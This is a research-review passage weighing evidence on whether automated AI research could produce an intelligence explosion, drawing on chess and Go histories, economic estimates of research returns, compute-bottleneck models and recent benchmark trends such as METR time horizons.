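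AI still has some room for a similar gain. A model without long-term memory loses what it learns during a task when the task ends. If developers gave a million copies a shared memory that worked well, the copies might accumulate knowledge much faster than any one of them does now. That would be a reason to expect a speed-up when long-term memory starts to work, which could happen above or below human level.

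Culture is also hard to separate from individual reasoning. The two seem to have developed at about the same time in human evolution, and chimpanzees raised by people do not learn physics. So our ancestors may have crossed a threshold in their ability to reason, to share knowledge, or both. We have only one such species to study, so we cannot tell from the historical record which mattered more.

In his review of Bostrom's book, Davis argues that more intelligence does not reliably bring a corresponding increase in power. Brains grew far more in size and complexity before humans appeared than they did between apes and humans, yet that earlier growth gave animals nothing like human power. This is a good objection to treating the step from apes to humans as typical and expecting every later step to be as dramatic. But a threshold would also produce a long period of growth with little effect,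 followed by a very large effect. Davis's point therefore leaves open whether intelligence beyond human level would increase power as much as the last step did or as little as the earlier ones.

### How wide the human range is

Bostrom places a village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a scale of intelligence, which implies that AI would pass through the human range quickly. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* presents evidence that this range is wide. In a 1950s study, the most productive researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Training, motivation and special talents may explain part of these gaps, so the gaps are an imperfect measure of differences in intelligence.

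Computer programs provide a more direct test. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports that a program played at a beginner's rating of about 800 in 1957 and that another passed the highest human rating in 2006. Draughts programs started beating novices around 1956 and reached the world champion's level in 1994 (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020). Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the human range (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). Korzekwa (2020) estimates about 21 years for the video game StarCraft, although that period ends with a victory over a strong professional, not the best player in the world.

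By contrast, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that AI took only three years to go from beating untrained people at recognizing photographs to beating a trained person. The tests were based on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures.

| Task | First attempt to beginner level | Beginner to top human level |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years |
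| Draughts | 4 to 10 years | 33 to 38 years |
| Go | up to 19 years | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft | about 0 years | about 21 years |
| ImageNet photographs | more than 14 years | 3 years |

The first column matters as much as the second because Bostrom claims that the human range is narrow compared with everything below it. Nearly all the difficulty of chess was inside the human range, while most of the difficulty of recognizing photographs was below it. This is probably because people invented chess to be easy to start and hard to master, so a program that knows the rules and looks a move or two ahead already plays like a beginner. Many animals, on the other hand, recognize objects well, and that ability took evolution a very long time to produce.

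AI research may be more like the photographs in this respect. Even a poor researcher has to read, write programs and reason about what might go wrong, and machines could do very little of this for most of the history of AI. The most recent measurements also suggest that AI crosses the range of human ability quickly. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, estimates that on technical and scientific tests the best models passed average people in late 2022 and experts in the tested field about three years later, in 2025. Reaching the level of average people had taken more than sixty years of AI research. The estimate is rough because it relies on only two to four scores for most of the human groups, and the tests contain well-defined questions instead of open-ended research. Three years is also much longer than the month that Bostrom thought possible.

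AI can be slow to close even a small gap in ability. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, systems that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina started just below expert level and took about ten years to reach it. How long AI spends within the human range depends on how hard people work on the task and how fast the field is advancing, as well as on how wide the range is.

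The results for games still need an explanation, since human brains are so alike. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a Slate Star Codex blog post, starts with Grace's theory that everyone carries harmful mutations, some more than others. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it work worse, but this does not mean that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. If ordinary people differ from Einstein partly in this way, their brains can have almost the same design as his but very different abilities. The similarity of human brains would then be poor evidence that engineers could get from one level to the other quickly.

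### Whether progress sped up beyond the best humans

Chess has the best data on what happens after machines surpass people. Between 1957 and 2006, the rating of the best program rose from about 800 to 2,902, or 43 points a year. By 2020 it reached 3,558, a gain of 47 points a year. The 1957 rating comes from a graph without a stated source, and other estimates for that period go as high as 1,200, which would make the earlier pace 35 points a year. So progress continued at about the same rate or slightly faster, and these figures show no sharp change when machines overtook the world champion.

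Go programs had improved fairly gradually until AlphaGo, a system from the AI company DeepMind, made a large leap. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in May 2017, and that October a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. By the usual rating formula, that is a gain of about 360 points in five months, far faster than anything in the chess record, though matches between two versions of one program can exaggerate the difference. The new version had learned entirely by playing against itself. A better method therefore produced rapid progress near the top of the human range, but the leap had begun before AlphaGo passed the best players. Progress on photographs, by contrast, slowed after 2015.

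These records are evidence against the idea that matching human performance is enough to change the pace of progress. They do not show how automating research would affect that pace, because people still designed the chess programs after 2006.

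## Evidence from economics on whether research gets harder

Economists have studied how much progress a field gets from additional research effort, which partly determines whether automated research would speed up AI. If each improvement to AI takes much more work than the last, progress could slow down even after machines start doing the research.

### Thorstad's reasons to expect slower growth

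Thorstad argues that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are made, just as fishing gets slower in a pond when the easiest fish are caught first and none are put back. In the 1950s, for example, every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

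Thorstad's example closest to AI is chip research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, estimates that its productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad also uses this fall to argue against Bostrom's model, and adds that most forecasters think Moore's law has already ended or will end this decade.

Machines might avoid part of this problem. Research in an old field is slow partly because newcomers have so much to learn, and machines can store and copy knowledge easily. Thorstad accepts this, but replies that the easy discoveries have already been made, whether people or machines do the research. He warns that even a mild decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

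He also expects bottlenecks. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power plants, which nobody can suddenly build thousands of times faster. Software can have bottlenecks too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of model training much more than others, which would produce "growth spurts" that stall until AI can also improve the rest.

Thorstad's next reason is that growth faces physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes the chips overheat. Such limits cap growth, but they don't show that it will be slow before it reaches them. Transistor counts rose more than thirty-million-fold before the size of atoms became a serious obstacle.

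Thorstad's last reason, which he also uses in his criticism of Bostrom, is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. Yudkowsky described a similar possibility in 2013 and called it an "intelligence fizzle". If ability grows only with the logarithm of the work put into it, an AI that uses its gains to improve itself further will soon improve very little, and even millions of machine geniuses will achieve little more than one.

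### Why harder research can still go faster

Suppose a company runs 100 copies of a program that does AI research. The copies take 12 months, or 1,200 researcher-months, to double the efficiency of the company's software, so the same computers can now run 200 copies. The next doubling is 41% harder and takes 1,697 researcher-months. Progress still speeds up, because 200 copies finish that work in eight and a half months.

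The result depends on whether research gets harder faster than the workforce grows. Economists express this with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If AI does all the research, a rule for the speed of progress follows in four steps.

1. Doubling cumulative research doubles efficiency r times, so a single doubling of efficiency requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
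2. Because cumulative research grows by this factor every time, the additional research for each doubling is also 2^(1/r) times the amount for the doubling before.
3. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of machine researchers, and therefore the research they do in a month.
4. Dividing the research by the monthly rate shows that each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

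The table applies the rule to a first doubling of 12 months. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 16 years | 512 years | 1,023 years |
| 0.83 | 13.8 months | 21 months | 43 months | 21 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
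| 2 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 0.5 months | 3.3 years |

With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. With r = 2, the doubling times shrink from 12 months to 8.5, 6, 4.2 and so on, and the whole infinite series adds up to about 41 months. The dividing line is r = 1, where growth is exponential. Values just above and just below 1 give similar results for the first few doublings, so an explosion with r = 1.2 would be hard to recognize at the start.

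Research gets harder in every row of the table, because 2^(1/r) is greater than 1 for any positive r. With r = 2, the tenth doubling takes about 23 times as much research as the first, but 512 times as many researchers are working on it. This weakens Thorstad's warning about many rounds of self-improvement. He says in a footnote that his claim is about how much progress a fixed amount of research produces, not how much research machines would supply. To rule out an explosion on these grounds, he would have to show that r is below 1.

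The rule also changes what follows from Thorstad's point about linear performance. Suppose each doubling of efficiency adds only 10 points to an AI system's ability, on a scale like a chess rating. With r = 2, the first 10 points take 12 months, the next 10 take eight and a half, and each later 10 take less time still, so the system gains 100 points in 40 months. His point still matters for the size of the result, because 100 points might be a modest improvement even though efficiency has grown a thousandfold.

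One generous assumption in the rule is that doubling the number of researchers doubles the research, although people working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. If doubling the researchers made progress only 1.41 times as fast and r stayed at 2, the dividing line would still be r = 1, but the doublings would take about 75 months in total instead of 41.

The rule also implies that enough researchers can make up for a lack of talent. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because enough first-year computer science students could then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. More efficient software lets a company run more copies of the same AI researcher, but the copies may all get stuck on the same problem.

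### What the chip industry shows

Moore's law is a standard example of research getting harder, but its value of r is high. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort rose eighteenfold, which is slightly more than four doublings. So r, the number of doublings in output per doubling of research effort, was about 5. If transistors had done the research themselves, each doubling would have taken a little over half as long as the one before. But people did the research, and the number of engineers does not double each time the number of transistors does.

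This example shows that an industry can need more and more research and still have returns far above 1. But it is poor evidence about AI because, as Thorstad points out, transistors are not intelligence. A chip with twice as many transistors does not do twice as much chip design.

The figure of 5 also depends on how Bloom and his co-authors measured research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, cite critics who argue that the findings on Moore's law change under other reasonable measures. They also reanalyzed the Bloom team's data on American productivity (the output the economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital). They estimated r at about 0.25, but could not rule out statistically that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. Because these estimates differ so widely, neither the chip industry nor the whole economy is a reliable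 guide to AI software.

### Estimates for software

Researchers can measure software efficiency without deciding what intelligence is. They choose a level of performance and record how much less computing power later programs need to reach it. The research input is harder to define. For a chess program, it could be the work of that program's own developers or of everyone who works on game-playing programs. The narrower group often grows much faster, so counting only its work gives a lower estimate of r.

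Computer chess has the most detailed data. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They converted 255 measurements of its playing strength into gains in efficiency, counting each gain of about 99 rating points as a doubling of efficiency. Their measure of research input was the number of tests Stockfish's developers ran each day. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value is probably below 1 but could be slightly above it. Simply dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of testing would have given 2.4, almost three times as much.

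For four other kinds of software, their only figure for progress was an average doubling time, and they used the number of authors publishing on the subject as the input. In the table below, reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error, linear programming is finding the best use of limited resources, and logic solvers are programs that look for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions. The ranges are 90% intervals, except for chess, where Tadepalli calculated a 95% interval from the standard error.

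| Software | Efficiency doubled every | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | varied, 2013–2024 | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | 9 months, 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months, 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Logic solvers | 2 years, 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but four of the five ranges include values below 1. The ranges don't account for possible errors in the model or the measure of research, so the real uncertainty is larger. Erdil and colleagues call inferences from so little data tentative.

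Two papers from Forethought, a research organization, apply such estimates directly to the intelligence explosion. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude that the feedback from AI research could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli lists their range for r as 1 to 4. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a central value for r of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, based on computer vision. The two papers are not independent evidence, because both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, according to the forum version of Davidson and Houlden's paper.

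Language models matter more here than computer vision. Tadepalli cites Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 estimate of 1.89 for language models, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. It is the only estimate for AI software whose whole range is above 1.

The newest estimates are closer to the dividing line. Tadepalli's October 2026 estimate of r is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. It compares growth in the efficiency of AI systems, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in the staff of leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. Unlike most earlier estimates, it relies mainly on the cost of running finished models, which determines how many machine researchers a company can afford. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research input both triple each year, which gives an r of exactly 1.

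These results depend heavily on how fast efficiency is growing, which nobody outside the companies knows well. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research input triples each year, the lowest estimate gives an r of about 0.4, which implies that progress would soon fade, while the highest gives about 2.1, which implies that it would accelerate sharply. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion never occurs when efficiency growth is in the slowest fifth of its range, but occurs 85% of the time when it is in the fastest fifth.

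### When AI does only part of the research

The rule for r assumes that machines already do all the research. Tadepalli instead assumes that AI takes over research tasks gradually, and derives a second condition, that the share of tasks only people can do must shrink fast enough. Otherwise those tasks limit the pace of research, however many machine researchers there are. If that share shrinks but efficiency stops improving, the company has to spread a fixed number of machine researchers over more and more tasks.

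Tadepalli estimates the second condition from the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and finds that AI probably meets it by a wide margin. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak and come from past AI development. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, which is a more reliable finding.

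Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and estimate how much each additional point raises the productivity of AI research. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if that gain is at least 15%. They calculate a gain of roughly 9% per point since early 2025, using a survey of Anthropic's engineers that they think overstates the benefit. The feedback was therefore probably too weak to sustain acceleration over that period, even with r at 1, but they expect the gain per point to be rising.

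### Whether computing power would hold research back

AI research needs experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need computing power. Most estimates of r count only people, although the companies' computing power was also growing quickly. If the additional experiments produced much of the progress, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution. In that case, if a company suddenly had a million machine researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might have to wait for results.

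The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well one input can replace another. In the invented cases below, the number of researchers grows while computing power stays fixed, and the two inputs start out equally important. The figures show how many times faster research goes.

| Increase in researchers | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
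| 100 times | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |

With σ = 0, additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments. With σ = 0.5, they help at first but can at most double the pace. For any σ below 1, fixed computing power limits how much additional researchers can raise the pace. Above 1 there is no such limit, because researchers can make up for fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better.

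In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and they inferred σ from how strongly companies shifted towards it. A stronger shift implies that computing power can more easily replace researchers.

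Their first model gives a σ of 2.58, so an explosion would be possible if returns to research were high enough. The second model assumes that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest current AI models. Those AI models have grown so much that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even as computing power became cheaper. The second model gives a σ of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

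If σ is below 1, an explosion requires improvements to become so much easier over time that a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. Their two models therefore lead to nearly opposite conclusions from the same 27 observations.

Neither model is clearly better. If the first were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not change its result, but doing so changes the result completely. The second has a serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. This effectively assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio did change.

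Even the figure for 2024 is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs took 10%. The same error in every year would not affect σ, but a ratio this uncertain for one year may well have changed over a decade. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive.

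In the summary of *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson reply to the bottleneck argument by pointing out that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can run more of them. This reply works if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size. It fails in Whitfill and Wu's second model, where every improvement also makes the best AI model more powerful, and a test close to that AI model's scale still takes the same share of the chips.

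Researchers could overcome this obstacle by learning from much smaller experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of the size were equally informative, a company could run a thousand times as many. But that would be a one-time gain unless machines kept getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Eth and Davidson also consider a second obstacle, the months it takes to train a new system from scratch, and argue that researchers could work around both.

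Past efficiency gains may have depended on growing computing power. Tadepalli cites a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without specific innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a gain of about 2.6-fold was independent of the size of the training run. The rest came from changes that help large models more than small ones. If only the 2.6-fold gain would have happened without more computing power, Tadepalli's method would give an r of about 0.1, far too low for an explosion.

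That figure is probably too pessimistic for today's companies, which already train at a very large scale and may have many improvements left that work at that scale. But it shows why past values of r may not apply to an explosion driven by software alone. Every estimate comes from a period when computing power was growing and people did most of the research, whereas in the hypothesized explosion computing power stays fixed and machines do the research.

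Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing this more directly with an experiment in which companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and compare their progress. AI systems could replace some of the people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

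## Evidence from the measured progress of AI systems

Benchmarks measure how fast AI systems have improved, whatever the cause. If human level is a special threshold, performance should jump or begin a lasting acceleration as AI passes it. AI has now overtaken people at enough tasks to make this worth checking.

### Time horizons

METR rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person takes. Most of the tasks involve software. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI progress, each model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half, so a model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person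 five hours. The model itself may need only minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their co-authors at METR (2025), who introduced the measure, found that the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes and that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. After revising its tasks, METR (2026) still found a long-run doubling time of 196 days. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) noticed a faster pace that year. METR's latest figures, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), are a doubling about every 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

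| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | METR |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold | Greenblatt |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold | Greenblatt |
| Latest rate, November 2026 | about 110 days | 10-fold | Kinniment and colleagues |

The doubling time keeps getting shorter, as it would at the start of an intelligence explosion. But a single speedup that took a year or two to show up fully would look much the same. The last row is also hard to compare with the others because of the new tasks.

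The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. The forum author ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error could more than double or halve the horizons. Estimates of long horizons are especially uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too low. METR measured 27 hours in November, close to the original guess, although on different tasks.

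Doublings of the time horizon may also represent unequal gains in ability. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed this range by March 2025, so it cannot explain the faster doubling since then. It made earlier progress look faster than it was, and correcting for it would probably make the recent acceleration larger.

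### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines results from many benchmarks, so researchers can use it to compare models tested on different benchmarks. From September 2024, the best score rose by about 14 points a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, above the earlier trend. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

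Five points are about four months of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity only if it equals at least ten years of progress, so a model would have needed a lead of about 140 points. That standard is demanding for such a fast-moving field, but even a jump worth two years would have been obvious.

Epoch AI found better evidence of acceleration. It fitted straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves to four measures of AI ability, then checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. The evidence was strong for three of the four measures, including the index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The cause seems to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released its first in September 2024, when the best time horizon was still under an hour. The acceleration therefore coincided with a new way of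 training models, and came well before AI could do a day of a skilled person's work.

The pace may have risen again since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, a period that already includes the first year of reasoning models. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

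Some of this could be a jump, since scores for Anthropic's public models also fit a single step up at Claude Mythos, the first model in a new and larger family, with no other change of pace. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that this reading was valid but argues that scores for unreleased models rule it out. Another forum author, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that they fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Grace found that in older technologies, too, a change of speed usually came with a jump.

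Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that such comparisons need a scale with equal units, such as degrees Celsius, and that no measure of AI ability has equal units. Gaining twice as many points a year need not mean twice the progress. This objection is correct, and it applies equally to claims that progress has been steady. Extending the earlier trend would still have predicted lower scores than the models achieved. This shows that the trend in scores changed, but not how much ability changed.

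### Sudden success and all-or-nothing scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, Mowshowitz reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3%. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Only the standard scores are comparable with those from March, since changing the setup raised the same model's score by almost 30 points.

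Even a rise in scores from under 1% to 79% in eight months is weak evidence of a jump in ability. The designers wanted puzzles that people could solve and models at the time could not, so the scores had to start near zero. Such scores do not show how close a model is to solving the puzzles, and models may have been getting steadily closer for years.

Researchers have argued about this kind of sudden success since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) listed tasks at which small models did little better than chance while models above a certain size did much better. The paper called these abilities emergent because they could not be predicted from the results of small models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from the scoring. Many of the tests gave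 credit only for a completely correct answer, and with partial credit the same models improved smoothly.

The table shows how this happens. It assumes that an answer is correct only if every step is correct, and that mistakes in different steps are independent.

| Accuracy on each step | 10-step answers correct | 50-step answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
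| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Accuracy on each step rises by less than five percentage points between the third row and the last, but the share of correct 50-step answers rises from 8% to 95%. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that no sudden change in the model is needed to explain this. But users often care about the all-or-nothing result, because a proof with one false step is invalid. A smooth gain in accuracy can therefore have a real threshold effect on a model's usefulness.

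The same arithmetic affects time horizons. If a model has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake for each minute that a task would take a person, its 50% horizon is 69 minutes. If the chance is 0.1%, the horizon is eleven and a half hours. A model that learned to catch nearly all its own mistakes could have a very long horizon without being cleverer than a careful person, so even a rapid rise in horizons would not by itself show that an intelligence explosion had begun.

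### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for making advanced AI safe in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They assume that progress will be approximately continuous, meaning that general AI abilities will not make large jumps if inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually. The plan depends on this assumption because developers can test their safety methods on one generation of AI and adjust them for the next only if the next is not radically different. A single step from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete would almost certainly bring a major unforeseen problem, but they judge that AI progress "does not appear to be this discontinuous".

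The record supports them so far. Greenblatt noted in August 2025 that companies had completed several training runs much bigger than the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, without any very large jump in capability. The step at Claude Mythos is not a clear exception, because Mythos was a larger model, and capability that rises smoothly with computing power can still jump from one month to the next when computing power does.

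This kind of continuity does not limit how fast ability can rise. Suppose ability rises by 10 points every time research effort doubles. If effort doubles once a year, ability rises by 10 points a year. If machine researchers make effort double every month, ability rises by 120 points a year. The relation between effort and ability is equally smooth in both cases. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that continuity does not limit speed, and they consider a runaway feedback loop in automated research plausible. Their argument therefore counts against a sudden leap in ability but not against an intelligence explosion.

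The assumption of continuity also allows for threshold effects, because it covers general abilities and not everything that depends on them. A system's accuracy on each step of a long and dangerous task can rise smoothly with computing power while its success rate on the whole task rises abruptly from almost zero to almost 100%. Developers who rely on continuity would need to measure accuracy on each step, because the success rate would give them little warning.

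### Open problems in mathematics

AI has so far progressed most abruptly in mathematics. In the summer of 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Early in 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt, in an interview with Epoch AI, still called olympiad gold a good baseline for what the best models could do, though AI had by then helped settle a few open problems. That August, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems at once. On October 6 it published results on 372 problems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

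A simple count of solved mathematical problems would mean little, because many open problems are obscure. On a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, 111 changed from "open" to "solved" in the twenty months to August 2025, some of them because someone had noticed an old solution (Quanta Magazine, 2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) instead ranked problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record was four in a year. By AI Impacts' method, this is a discontinuity of over 33 years, though not a large one.

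The results jumped, but the ability behind them may have grown steadily. Open problems are ones that nobody has solved, so the easiest of them lie roughly where human ability ends. Suppose that the best mathematicians have an ability of 100 and that a list of open problems has one at each difficulty from 101 to 200. A machine that starts at 70 and steadily gains 10 points every three months solves nothing for nine months, then ten problems in every quarter that follows. Human level is a real threshold here, but only because people had already solved the easier problems, which are therefore not on the list.

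Several facts favor this explanation. AI went from solving school contest problems to solving a few open problems and then hundreds, which looks more like gradual progress than a single leap. In October it was still far from the top of the range. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on only about 9% of them, and some of those results cover only special cases. They estimate that the computing for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Once a model can solve such problems at all, its owner can try it on thousands at the same time, which no group of mathematicians could do.

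AI may also have been drawing on a stock of unused methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized one of his favorite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. This is one mathematician's account of two solutions, but it resembles the overhang Bostrom described. Models had long been able to train on the published methods but only later became good enough to combine them this way. Such a stock can run out. At the rate of those six months, the rest of djbinder's top 100 would be solved in about 13 months, though the remaining problems are probably harder.

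This evidence doesn't rule out a jump in ability as well. Mowshowitz wrote in August that it was unclear how far Astra surpassed earlier models at mathematics. A direct test would be to give older models the same 4,000 problems and the same computing power, with credit for partial progress. A sharp break in scores between models would point to a jump in ability, and a smooth rise to a threshold in usefulness.

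### Uneven ability

AI is still below human level at some work that is harder to check than a proof. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives two examples from METR's November update. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same month, AI helped to prove a conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859.

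One likely reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) works best when a computer can check each attempt. A computer can check many programs and proofs this way, but not the choice of a research direction.

The gap exists within software too. The writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons with records of real work at AI companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based figures are 33 times as long as OpenAI's measurement and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam inferred the benchmark-based figures from scores on the Epoch index. A large difference is still plausible, because real tasks are messier than tests with a clear right answer.

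AI has therefore passed human level at different times in different tasks. It did so years ago in chess and Go and in 2026 on some famous open problems, but it has not yet done so in designing useful tests. The general acceleration on Epoch's measures began with a training method, not with AI passing human level in any of these tasks. This adds to the evidence from chess against a universal tipping point at human level. It is more limited evidence about the level at which AI can improve AI, because that work needs both programming, where AI is strong, and judgement, where it is weaker.

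### What remains of the "no inflection" claim

El Louadi claimed in November 2025 that AI progress had shown no inflection point. This was already doubtful, since Greenblatt had reported faster growth in time horizons that August, and it is now wrong for the main measures of ability. El Louadi also described progress as "sub-exponential", which is wrong at least for time horizons, which have grown exponentially since 2019 and faster than that recently.

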